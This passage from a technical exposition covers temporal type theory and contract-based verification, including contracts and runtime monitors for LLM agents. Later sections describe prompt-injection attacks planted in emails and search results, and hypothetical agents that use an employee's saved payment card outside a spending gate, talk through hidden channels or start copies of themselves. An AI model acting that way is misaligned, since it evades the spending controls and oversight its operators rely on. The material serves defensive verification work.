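Requiring P to be decidable removes the contradiction. For a given clock t, a decidable P(t) is either true on the whole interval under consideration or on no part of it. P therefore amounts to a complete list of the times at which the property holds, including times outside the interval. "Eventually P" is then a fact about the complete run, and a recording of the interval alone is not enough to determine whether it is true. Because it is true on all subintervals or on none, it counts as a safety property, but only trivially.

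Fong and colleagues describe the same difference by saying that temporal logic assumes "a kind of omniscience about the future," because a statement's truth at one moment may depend on what happens much later. In temporal type theory, information about a period normally belongs to intervals that contain that period.

We can also try to write "eventually" about a signal x that we observe only during the interval:

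∃(r : R). r ≥ 0 ∧ @[r, r] alert(x).

This formula is true on every interval of finite length, because we can choose r so large that the moment r lies after the end of the interval, and the modality then makes the statement true automatically. The formula therefore excludes nothing, like the earlier guarantee that an alert will come at some point. If we replace r ≥ 0 with 0 ≤ r ≤ 5, the formula can fail on an interval that starts before "now" and ends more than five seconds after it.

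An engineer can therefore verify a liveness requirement in LTL and import it as a fact about complete runs, or add a deadline to the requirement. An imported "eventually" sets no time limit, so it could not support a bound like the 105 seconds in the altitude proof.

### Undecidability

For some temporal logics, a model checker always finishes with a proof or a counterexample, though it may take exponential or even doubly exponential time. Schultz and Spivak, by contrast, call temporal type theory "wildly undecidable." A logic is undecidable if no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is provable. Temporal type theory includes arithmetic on the natural numbers with unrestricted quantifiers, which is enough to make a logic undecidable, and it also has signals, derivatives and predicates about predicates.

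Spivak and Schultz describe the trade-off as "much more expressive; much less 'automatable'." Speranzon and colleagues see giving up decidability as necessary for proving properties of continuous dynamics without first dividing time into steps. A computer can still check a finished proof in an undecidable logic, but a person usually has to find it.

Schultz and Spivak reply that parts of a proof can start out in other logics. An engineer can use a model checker to verify a claim about one component in that component's own logic, then translate the claim and use it as a premise in the proof about the whole system. If the original logic is classical, its statements go into the part of the topos where every statement is equivalent to its double negation.

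### What an imported proof saves

In the altitude proof, the collision avoidance device must command "climb" whenever the airplane is below 1,050 meters. Suppose the device runs a finite-state program that reads the altitude in whole meters once per second. A model checker could then help justify the device's contract.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Model the program as a finite transition system | engineer |
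| State the claim about its commands in LTL | engineer |
| Check the claim on every run | model checker |
| Translate the claim into temporal type theory | engineer, by fixed rules |
| Relate readings and ticks to the continuous signals | engineer |
| Derive the device's contract | engineer |
| Prove the altitude theorem from all the contracts | engineer |

For the fifth step, the engineer has to restate "the command is climb" for single moments before using the translation, because the statement is not decidable on an interval that contains a switch. The checked claim also covers only the moments when the program reads the altitude, so the engineer has to weaken the contract to allow for the delay between readings.

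The import removes the need to search through the program's runs, which may be a lot of work for a complicated device. It doesn't shorten the altitude proof, which already takes the device's contract as a premise. The import would avoid more work in a system made mostly of finite-state parts.

### Formalization in Coq or Lean

Coq, Lean and HOL are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written by a person. Schultz and Spivak wrote that such programs could validate proofs in their logic, and Fong and colleagues expected that all three could be "easily adapted" for this purpose. Corneli (2019), in *modal logic & temporal type theory*, suggested the project on a Lean forum, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no published formalization of the ten axioms or of the altitude proof.

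The ten axioms contradict the classical rule "P or not P," so adding them to an existing library would not be enough. One axiom says that for any clock t and rational number q, t < q is equivalent to the negation of q < t. Under the classical rule, every rational number would then be either below t or above it, and t would be a real number. But Schultz and Spivak derive from the axioms that no clock equals a real number, because a clock changes over time and a real number is constant.

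Lean's main mathematical library uses classical reasoning throughout. A formalization of temporal type theory would have to either avoid that reasoning or define the theory's formulas and proof rules as objects in Lean and prove things about them. Both approaches are possible in principle, but neither would let an engineer apply the library's calculus theorems directly inside the logic.

There was also no software for turning ordinary models into interval sheaves when Speranzon and colleagues wrote in 2018, and none appears to have come out since. *Sheaves as a Means of Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* (2026) does present a machine-checked theorem that partial designs of a system combine into exactly one overall design if every two of them are compatible. But these sheaves describe parts of an architecture, not behavior over time.

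### Versions that a computer could handle

Whole-number time would be easier to handle in software. *Discrete temporal type theory* (Spivak, 2018) gives a version of the logic for intervals with whole-number endpoints. An interval of length 1 has two instants and one step between them, so a statement about it has five possible truth values. It can be true nowhere, at the first instant only, at the second only, at both instants but not over the step, or everywhere. Intervals of length 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 2, 5, 14, 42 and 132 truth values, respectively.

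Because these numbers are finite, a program could check many rules about a finite graph by listing all paths of a given length. If a device can give any of three pieces of advice at each tick, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, paths of length 10. Checking them all would show whether the rule holds for that length, but the number of paths triples with every additional tick.

Spivak also defines an abbreviation that prevents the mistake in the first thermostat formula. To say that Q must be true whenever P is true during [d, u], he writes

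@[d, u] P ⇒ ↓[d, u] Q.

An engineer who always uses this form doesn't have to remember to add a modality to the conclusion.

For continuous time, Fong and colleagues suggest approximating each truth value by two finite lists of intervals, one where a statement surely holds and one where it surely fails. In the room that warms by 4 degrees per hour, suppose a monitor has confirmed that the temperature varies by at most 5 degrees over the first hour, and has measured a variation of 6 degrees over the first 90 minutes. The 5-degree rule must then hold on every part of the first hour and fail on every interval that contains the first 90 minutes. The lists don't determine whether it holds over the first 75 minutes.

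One can combine such lists without knowing the exact truth values. "P and Q" holds on an interval if both statements surely hold there, and it fails if either surely fails. Fong and colleagues call this only the beginnings of a computationally tractable approach. They also suggest that autonomous agents could exchange these lists to make their behavior predictable, for instance to avoid collisions.

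### Later extensions

Most later work extends the theory of machines rather than the logic. In *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems*, Zardini, Spivak and colleagues (2021) study components that respond to events instead of acting at fixed ticks. They show that these components are machines, so an engineer can wire them to continuous and synchronous ones, and they describe a robot's sensors, actuators and algorithms this way. *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems (Extended Version)* (2020) states that the framework does not yet cover all the earlier work on such systems and lists tools for synthesis, or constructing systems from specifications, as a future goal.

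The sheaves in this framework record which behaviors are possible but not how probable they are. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) studies systems with probabilities, defining a behavior as a map from a clock into the system. It applies this definition to Moore machines with random transitions. Each behavior of such a machine gives a behavior on its interface, as in the sheaf framework.

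In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) plan to connect interval sheaves to a more general theory of systems. They also plan to treat assume-guarantee reasoning by attaching certificates to systems, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs and can therefore be used to prove stability. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) studies this kind of certificate and cites the original work on interval sheaves. Kirchhoff also uses interval sheaves, restricted to intervals of positive length, in a mathematical argument rather than a tool.

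### Choosing a method

An engineer should try ordinary model checking first if a finite model captures the relevant behavior and LTL or MTL can express the requirement. The check is automatic, and if the model violates the requirement, the checker usually produces a run that shows the fault. Model checking is also the better method for a liveness requirement without a deadline.

If the requirement depends on continuous motion and the engineer can write one hybrid automaton for the system, a hybrid-system verifier is a better choice. Such a program calculates the set of states the automaton can reach, often overestimating it, or helps the engineer prove that the automaton avoids dangerous states. The altitude example is small enough for this approach, although the automaton would have to track commands the pilot has not yet carried out.

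The sheaf framework is worth considering when it is impractical to model the whole system as one automaton, for example because suppliers use different kinds of models or disclose only their contracts. The requirement must also be a safety property, and someone on the project must be able to write a constructive proof by hand and have others check it. Even then, if a component fits one of the other methods, the engineer should analyze it with that method's tool and import the result.

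## Writing contracts for a system that contains AI agents

A supplier who discloses only a contract usually knows how the component works, but the developer of an AI agent often does not. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending a message, running code or placing an order. The model is typically a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and nobody can tell from its billions of numerical parameters exactly what it will do. An engineer can still write a contract for the agent, because a contract describes only the signals at the ports.

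### The agent as a closed box

An agent's input ports carry the messages it receives and the results of its actions, and its output ports carry the messages it sends and the actions it takes. These events happen at irregular moments, with silence in between. Schultz and Spivak describe commands of this kind as a walk through a graph with a single vertex, which represents silence, and one edge for each possible command. For an agent, the graph needs one edge for each possible message or action.

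The box contains some sheaf of internal behaviors, whose germs include everything the agent remembers, but we don't need to know this sheaf. Schultz and Spivak remark that in proofs about systems "the machine itself is often irrelevant", because the proofs use only its contract. Schultz and colleagues also point out that we can reason about the whole system without specifying the states of its components.

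An engineer can replace an agent's model without redoing a proof about the whole system, as long as the new model meets the same contract. The proof has that contract as a premise, so the engineer only has to check the new model against it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that relies on this separation. It monitors the calls that an LLM agent makes to its tools and rejects any call that would break a contract. The paper reports tests on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, where a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. With one model, the system blocked 94% of the forbidden tasks when the agent only had the procedure in its instructions, and 98% when the monitor enforced it. With a weaker model and the same contracts, the figures were 45% and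 98%. The contracts carry over only between agents that use the same tools, because a new tool adds a new port.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a company has two agents that buy computing time, which the provider bills continuously. Each agent spends at most 8 units of money per minute. The company wants the two together to spend at most 100 units in any 10-minute window.

Let cᵢ(t) be the total that agent i has spent up to minute t. Each agent's contract is

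0 ≤ cᵢ(v) − cᵢ(u) ≤ 8(v − u) for all times u ≤ v in the section.

Together the agents can therefore spend 16 units per minute, or 160 in ten minutes. The system can exceed the company's limit even though both agents keep to their contracts.

The company could lower each agent's limit to 5 units per minute, since 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for agents that learn from rewards: their separate obligations can certify a shared safety goal only if together they imply that goal. The lower limits meet this condition, but they slow a busy agent even when the other is idle.

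### A gate that reads the ledger late

The company routes all orders through a gate. A ledger records the orders that get through, but each entry reaches the gate 2 minutes late. The gate therefore stays open only while the spending recorded between 10 and 2 minutes ago is below 68 units.

Let c(t) be the total that has passed through the gate up to minute t. The gate's contract, which covers the ledger too, is

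if the gate is open at t, then c(v) − c(u) < 68 for all u ≤ v in the section that lie between t − 10 and t − 2.

The contract limits spending in every part of the 8-minute period, not only in the whole, because a section may begin partway through the period. If the limit applied only when the section contained the whole period, a 10-minute section could have the gate open for the first 9 minutes, with 144 units of spending, and closed for the last minute. The contract would not exclude this section, because the section would not reach back 10 minutes from any moment when the gate was open. The real gate meets the stronger contract anyway, because no part of a period can contain more spending than the whole.

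We can now prove the limit for any window from minute w to minute w + 10.

1. Let s be any moment in the window when the gate is open. If s is more than 2 minutes after w, the agents spent less than 68 units between w and s − 2, by the gate's contract. They spent at most 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 units in the last 2 minutes before s, by their own contracts. The total from w to s is therefore less than 100.
2. If s is at most 2 minutes after w, the total from w to s is at most 32.
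3. If the gate is open at the end of the window, we take s = w + 10, and the proof is finished.
4. If the gate is closed for the whole window, the agents spend nothing.
5. Otherwise, the gate closes for the last time in the window at some moment e. Steps 1 and 2 apply to every moment just before e. Spending builds up continuously, so the total from w to e is at most 100. Nothing gets through after e, so the total for the whole window is also at most 100.

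Step 5 assumes that the gate switches only finitely many times in a window, which is always true if we model the gate's state as a walk.

In the following run, the agents start from zero and always spend as fast as they can, and the gate reopens as soon as its contract permits.

| Minutes | Gate | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6.25 | open | 100 |
| 6.25 to 12 | closed | 0 |
| 12 to 18.25 | open | 100 |

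At minute 6.25, the gate reads the first 4.25 minutes of spending, which amount to 68 units, and closes. By then the agents have spent exactly 100, so a threshold above 68 would be unsafe. If only one agent is active, it spends at most 8 × 8 = 64 units in the period the gate reads, so the gate stays open. That agent can keep spending 8 units per minute, which the lower limits would have prevented.

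The threshold depends on the delay and on the agents' spending rates. With a 5-minute delay, it would have to be 100 − 16 × 5 = 20, and with a delay of 6.25 minutes or more, no positive threshold would work. If the company replaces one agent with a model that may spend 12 units per minute, the agents can spend 40 units in 2 minutes, so the threshold must fall to 60. If the new model spends at most 6 units per minute, the proof still holds.

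The proof has no circular step, because neither agent's limit depends on what the other does. The proof doesn't show that the gate is useful, since a gate that never opens also meets the contract. The company would need a second contract that requires the gate to open under certain conditions.

### One limit glues and the other does not

The limit on each agent's rate still holds after gluing. Suppose an agent complies before and after minute p. For any times u < p < v, it spends at most 8(p − u) units between u and p and at most 8(v − p) between p and v, so it spends at most 8(v − u) in total. An auditor can therefore check the rate limit on separate recordings and conclude that it holds on the combined recording.

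Gluing together behaviors that each satisfy the window limit can produce one that violates it. Suppose the agents have no gate and spend nothing for 4 minutes, then 16 units per minute for 12 minutes, then nothing for another 4. An auditor who divides these 20 minutes into two halves finds 96 units in each and approves both, but the agents spend 160 units between minutes 5 and 15.

In temporal type theory, with c as the signal for total spending, the two limits are

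ċ ≤ 16 and ∀(t : Time). ↓[0, 10] (c(10) − c(0) ≤ 100).

The first limits both agents' combined rate, and the second applies only to intervals that contain the whole window.

Most real purchases happen all at once, which the rate limit forbids. An order for 5 units at a single instant breaks it, because the limit for a hundredth of a minute is only 0.08 units. The engineer can instead require each agent to spend at most 8 units in any one-minute window. This requirement does not glue, because an agent could spend 8 units at the end of one recording and 8 more at the start of the next. The proof still works, because it uses only the fact that each agent spends at most 16 units in any 2 minutes, which follows from the new requirement. The time of the last purchase in the window then replaces the moment e.

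### Existing work on contracts for AI agents

As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply the interval sheaves of Schultz and colleagues, or temporal type theory, to AI agents. The closest is *Sheaf-Theoretic Planning* (Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, 2026), a short report on robot planning. It assigns a set of consistent histories to each interval of time, with one sheaf for the world and another for a robot's memory. If a robot returns from charging and finds that something has moved, it searches for actions by others that would explain the difference.

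Their framework represents norms, or rules for the robots' conduct, as sheaves of constraints, but it has no contracts between components. Any subintervals that together make up an interval count as a cover of it. A norm therefore could not express the company's window limit, because it would have to allow both of the 10-minute halves above, and so also the 20-minute run they form.

Contract algebras, which supply operations for combining and comparing contracts, have had more use. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, mentioned earlier for its quotient operation, uses one. Xiao and colleagues use assume-guarantee contracts in linear temporal logic over finite runs. One of their contracts requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42, so the monitor rejects a $50 refund even after approval. Because an agent's session ends, they can also require that a confirmation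 eventually follow each refund, and count a missing one as a violation when the session closes. A safety contract on intervals would instead need a deadline for the confirmation.

The operators in their logic count the agent's actions rather than minutes. The monitor also keeps running totals, such as the number of calls or tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), but the company's window limit would need a total that also tracks time. ContrAgent checks each contract separately and looks for conflicts among them. Xiao and colleagues describe their formulation as only a first step toward composing agent contracts, which the purchasing example requires.

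*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, lists no study with a general compositional method for arbitrary arrangements of agents. It names collusion, role confusion and failures that spread from agent to agent as problems that cannot be reduced to the properties of individual agents. It also describes contracts between LLM agents as an open challenge, because the agents' outputs are nondeterministic.

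The composition theorem for safety contracts addresses part of this, since it holds for every fixed wiring diagram and lets a component respond to the same input in different ways, provided that its contract allows all of them. In the purchasing example, the composite contract also reveals a failure for which neither agent alone is responsible. Nondeterminism does make it harder to obtain evidence that an agent keeps its contract.

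### Channels missing from the diagram

The proof covers only the channels on the wiring diagram. Suppose one agent finds an employee's payment card saved on a website and spends 3 units per minute with it. These orders don't pass through the gate, and the ledger doesn't record them. Total spending can then reach 130 units in ten minutes, even though every statement in the proof is still true of the signals on those channels.

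An engineer can show this dependence by adding a port for unrecorded spending, with no contract on it. The strongest limit the engineer can then prove is 100 units plus whatever passes through the new port in the same ten minutes. To recover the company's limit, someone has to show that nothing can pass through that port, for example by removing the agents' access to every other means of payment. The composition rule covers only the channels in the diagram, so applying it cannot show that one is missing.

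The purchasing proof would still be valid if the agents could exchange messages through a hidden channel, because their limits hold whatever messages they receive. But the channel could undermine the reasons for believing in those limits. If the company tested each agent alone, it does not know how one would respond to requests from the other.

Agents can communicate through anything that one can change and another can observe, including shared files, web pages and the wording of an order. The gate is also a communication channel, because an agent that has spent little but finds the gate closed can infer that the other has been spending heavily. A cautious engineer therefore starts with a wire between every two agents and removes a wire only if something physically or technically prevents those two agents from communicating.

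### Agents that come and go

Schultz and Spivak define a system by a fixed, finite number of components and a fixed assignment of their ports to shared signals. A system that contains AI agents may not stay fixed in this way, because an agent with access to a computer can start copies of itself, hire another agent or connect to a new service.

The diagram can stay fixed if it includes a box for every agent that might exist, with a signal that shows whether the agent is active. The proof must then allow for all the boxes being active at once. With n agents, a 2-minute delay and 8 units per minute each, the threshold is 100 − 16n. It is 4 units for six agents and negative for seven, so the gate can handle at most six.

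In a better design, the gate must also let through at most 16 units per minute in total. The proof uses only the combined rate, so it works for any number of agents, including agents that try to spend as much as they can. The agents no longer need their own contracts for this requirement. The gate's ports still have to accommodate all the agents, for example by taking every order from a single queue.

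*A Temporal Cellular Sheaf Framework for Multi-Agent Systems with Switching Communication Topologies* (Fallin, Leal and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of controllers, such as those of vehicles, whose communication links appear and disappear. At each stage, a cellular sheaf assigns a space of possible states to each controller and each link, with linear maps from each controller's space to the spaces of its links. The temporal version assigns one of these structures to each interval of time. It divides an interval into two parts that share an instant, as the covers in Int do, but combines them differently, so that the network for the whole interval contains every link that existed during either part.

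*Time-Varying Data as Sheaves* (2026) describes the same construction and its counterpart, which records what persists throughout an interval. If two agents can communicate only in the first five minutes of a ten-minute interval, their link belongs to the cumulative network for that interval but not to the persistent one. For the hidden-channel problem, an engineer would want the cumulative network, because a single brief message can influence an agent.

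Fallin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the changing links, each controller's error in tracking a target shrinks to a small range around zero. This is a stability result, and their framework does not include contracts. The framework also starts from a list of all the links that may ever occur, so known links can open and close, but it does not account for unknown ones.

### Possible but improbable behavior

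A machine validates a contract only if all its behaviors comply, even the improbable ones. An LLM usually chooses each piece of its output at random, with some pieces much more likely than others, so it may keep a contract in thousands of trials and break it in the next. The sheaf of its behaviors doesn't record how likely each one is, so a single possible violation means that the LLM does not validate the contract. Schultz and colleagues hoped to add probabilistic behaviors to the framework, but the contracts and proofs described here do not include them.

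*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. In one example, a robot visits patients' rooms on a caregiver's instructions. The first layer of checks compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's intentions and the applicable rules. The second checks whether the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and the third monitors its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the product of the first layer's probability and the conditional probabilities of the other two.

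Adding up the chances of failure also gives a lower bound on the probability that a system meets its contract, without using conditional probabilities. Suppose that, over an hour, each of the two agents keeps its rate limit with probability 0.99 and the gate keeps its contract with probability 0.999. The probability that at least one of the three fails is then at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.021. If none of them fails, the purchasing proof guarantees the window limit, so the limit holds for the hour with probability at least 0.979. The failures need not be independent.

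If the company installs a second gate as a backup, the chance that both gates fail depends on whether they fail independently. It is one in a million if they do, but may still be one in a thousand if both run the same faulty software.

The calculation also gives a weaker guarantee over longer periods. Over 48 hours, the chances of failure add up to more than 1, so the sum no longer guarantees anything. Bensalem and colleagues list further problems, including how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent and what happens to those probabilities when conditions change after deployment. They call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in checking LLM agents during operation.

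### From words to signals

A company may also want its agents to avoid harmful purchases. No port has a signal for "harmful," so the engineer has to replace it with a predicate on signals, such as "the product is on a list of prohibited chemicals." A proof that an agent satisfies the contract then shows only that it buys nothing on the list. An agent that buys two permitted chemicals and explains how to combine them into something harmful still complies.

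Xiao and colleagues build their contracts from a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. An LLM can translate a written requirement into a formula with gaps, which a program fills with tests from the set. ContrAgent then turns the formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original requirement. This comparison matters because the automatic checks can find contracts that contradict each other but cannot detect a consistent contract that misstates the requirement.

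Experiments with ContrAgent show where such predicates fail to capture the intended meaning. One replayed recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. The contracts blocked an action if its target, such as the recipient of a message, came from one of these texts rather than from the user and was not legitimate for the task. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others worked through the text of its reply. In the other 18% of missed attacks, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

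More ports would help with some of the first group, since a contract can also cover the text of a reply. They would not be enough for the second group, where the contract already covers the relevant signal but the predicate cannot distinguish the harmful call from a proper one. In another test, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe cases in 571 records of agents' behavior. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to harms that come from what an exchange means rather than from a breach of procedure.

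The purchasing limit has the same weakness. If the company's concern is waste, the limit of 100 units addresses it only indirectly. In the run described above, the agents spend 100 units every 12 minutes, or 12,000 units a day, without breaking the limit, and all of it could go to computers that nobody uses. To rule that out, the company would need another port that shows how much of the computing time its staff use, and a contract that relates this signal to the spending.

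## Showing that an AI component meets its contract

The composition theorem derives a guarantee about the whole system from guarantees about its components, so someone has to establish those first. The maker of a furnace can measure how much heat it supplies. For a component that contains a neural network, an engineer can try to prove a property of the network, check the component while it runs, or test it many times.

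### Proving a property of a neural network

After training, a simple neural network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, so it can serve as a memoryless component. A typical contract requires its output to be in one region whenever its input is in another. This contract applies to each instant separately, so it still holds after gluing, unlike the five-second rule.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with 0. Here is a tiny example, with an input x between 0 and 2:

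y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that y ≤ 2. We therefore split the input range at 1. Below 1, the second term is 0, so y = x ≤ 1. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Verification programs similarly compute bounds and split a case when the bounds are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

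An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. It thus settled about 94% of the problems, and the organizers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer. The main track had 16 benchmarks a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but participants vote on which benchmarks to include, so the totals don't measure progress from one year to the next.

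The table shows some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | the controller is stable within a region | 80 |
| Controllers with safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | the system stays in a safe set of states | 12 |
| Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | the advice is acceptable in specified encounters | 186 |
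| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | changes to selected pixels don't change the class | 18 |

The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, but the properties checked on it concern small changes to particular images. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as LLMs, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. An LLM with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times as large as the largest network, and its contract would have to cover long sequences of messages and actions rather than small changes to one input.

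Even networks trained to be verifiable can be hard to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it failed to finish 5% of them overall and 14% for the worst network. One network classified 84% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the classification was correct and that no small change to the image would alter it.

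The controller benchmarks are closer to the contracts in an interconnected system. The cersyve benchmark combines a controller, the equations of the system it controls and a safety certificate into one network. A verifier tries to prove that the system cannot leave the certified set of states. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers the system's whole future, not just one output. But these systems have at most six state variables. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network approximates the drone's dynamics, so the proof applies to the approximation. The engineer still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

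The 2026 competition also introduced a specification format that can describe several uses of the same network in one property. An engineer needs such a format to state directly how a controller may respond over several ticks.

A program can wrongly report that it has proved a property. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place program, 955 from an early prototype, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the right answer is usually unknown in advance, so a false report of proof may go unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the result near the boundary of a property.

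### Checking the rules while the system runs

If an engineer cannot prove that a component keeps its contract, a monitor can check the data at its ports. This works well for safety contracts because every violation shows up in a finite recording. *PerceMon* (2021) describes software that generates these monitors for perception systems, which interpret data from cameras and other sensors. The engineer writes rules about where objects are and how they change over time. A rule might require that a car detected in the middle of one image not vanish from the next. The software works with a driving simulator and a widely used platform for robot software.

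A monitor that only observes can report a violation but cannot prevent it. To guarantee the contract, the monitor must be able to intervene in time and have a safe action to take.

Suppose an AI pilot controls an airplane that descends at no more than 10 meters per second and must not drop below 1,000 meters. Whenever the altitude falls below 1,050 meters, a monitor switches control to a simple routine that gets the airplane climbing within 5 seconds. The airplane loses at most 50 meters before it starts to climb, so it never drops below 1,000 meters, whatever the AI pilot does. The proof needs contracts for the altimeter, the monitor, the routine and the airplane, but none for the AI pilot. The gate in the purchasing example can play the same role if it also limits the rate of spending.

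This method works only if the monitor's inputs show that danger is approaching. An altimeter can show that an aircraft is getting too low, but a self-driving car has no instrument that detects every pedestrian its camera misses.

### Diagnosing faults in a self-driving car

A car usually has other sensors, such as radar and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. If the camera and the radar disagree about whether someone is on the road, at least one of them is wrong. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) developed a method for diagnosing faults from such disagreements. As of October 2026, their method appears to be the closest anyone has come to applying the mathematics of temporal type theory to systems with AI components.

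The method builds on earlier work on computers whose processors test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone extended this work to parts that produce different kinds of output and interact over time. They also described the method using topos theory, which let them state what can be diagnosed over any interval of time.

Their main tool is a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. Suppose a car compares the outputs of its camera, lidar and radar in pairs, and a test fails whenever at least one of its two sensors is faulty. The possible results are as follows.

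| Faulty sensors | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | pass | pass | pass |
| camera | fail | fail | pass |
| lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| radar | pass | fail | fail |
| two or three | fail | fail | fail |

The results identify the faulty sensor if there is at most one, but if there are two, they don't show which two. A graph is κ-diagnosable if the tests identify the faults whenever there are at most κ, so this graph is 1-diagnosable.

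Two faulty sensors may make the same mistake. If the lidar and the radar both miss a pedestrian whom the camera sees, their outputs agree. The lidar–radar test passes and the other two fail, which is the result in the table for a faulty camera. The monitor would then report the camera as faulty, although it is the only sensor that works.

The 2020 work included a monitoring program called PerSyS, which was tested in a driving simulator on Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source software for self-driving cars. Some of the simulated situations had caused real accidents. PerSyS detected failures and correctly identified faults in less than 5 milliseconds on a single processor core.

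In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone extended the method and tested it more thoroughly. They monitored Apollo's camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that combines their results. The graph had 16 possible faults, such as a missed obstacle or a position wrong by more than 2.5 meters, and 18 tests that compared the modules' outputs in pairs.

The number of faults this graph can diagnose depends on what we assume about the tests. If a test fails whenever any of the faults it covers is present, the graph is 5-diagnosable. If a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present, as when two sensors make the same mistake, the graph is 3-diagnosable. If a test may pass even when only some of them are present, the number drops to zero, because a fault may then have no effect on the results.

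Antonante and colleagues therefore also developed methods that estimate which faults are likely. They collected 1,650 sets of test results from simulated drives, and used most of them for training and the rest for evaluation. Their best method on this graph correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. A simple rule that marks everything connected to a failed test as faulty achieved 84.9%, and one that marks whichever sensor the designers trust least achieved 92.4%, so the more complicated method seems to add little to overall accuracy. It raised fewer false alarms than the simple rules, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real, but it found only about two thirds of the faults present.

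In another simulation, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.5 seconds' warning. But as the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view while neither the camera nor the lidar was detecting it. Because the two faulty sensors agreed, every test passed and the alarm stopped for a while.

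The 2022 work uses graphs, probability and machine learning rather than topos theory, and nobody appears to have developed the topos-theoretic part further. Neither study proves that a camera or lidar detector meets a contract. At most, they guarantee that the monitor finds the faults if there are few enough of them and the assumption about the tests holds.

### What tests can establish

The monitor's accuracy figures come from a sample of situations, so they can show that failures are rare, but not that they are impossible. If a component passes all of n independent trials, its probability of failure is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 successful trials, for example, the bound is about 1%.

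It is therefore impractical to establish very low failure rates by testing. To support the claim that it meets NextGen's target of one error per billion flight hours, the system would have to run for about 3 billion hours (more than 340,000 years) without an error. Antonante and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which would need billions of miles of test driving in representative conditions, repeated after every software update.

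They also prove a bound for their monitor. Suppose we count its mistakes in n independent samples, each with N possible faults. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of mistakes per sample exceeds the observed average by at most

N √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 16 possible faults, 1,650 samples and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.53 mistakes per sample. The bound requires samples that are independent and represent the conditions of use. But the monitor's samples were taken every 0.3 seconds during simulated drives, so successive samples are often nearly identical, and the real margin may be larger. Real roads may also differ from the simulator.

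Combining test results for several components weakens them further. Suppose a system works whenever all ten of its components keep their contracts, and each component has passed 300 trials without a failure. The trials give an upper bound of 1% on each component's failure probability, so the bound for the system is 10%. But each component's bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten bounds are right may be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

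Suppose we want 95% confidence that the whole system fails in at most 1% of its uses. One way is to show, with 99.5% confidence for each of its ten components, that the component fails in at most 0.1% of uses. This takes about 5,300 trials without a failure per component, or 53,000 in total. Testing the assembled system directly takes about 300 trials without a failure. Component tests may still be the better choice if they are much cheaper, or if testing the assembled system would be dangerous.

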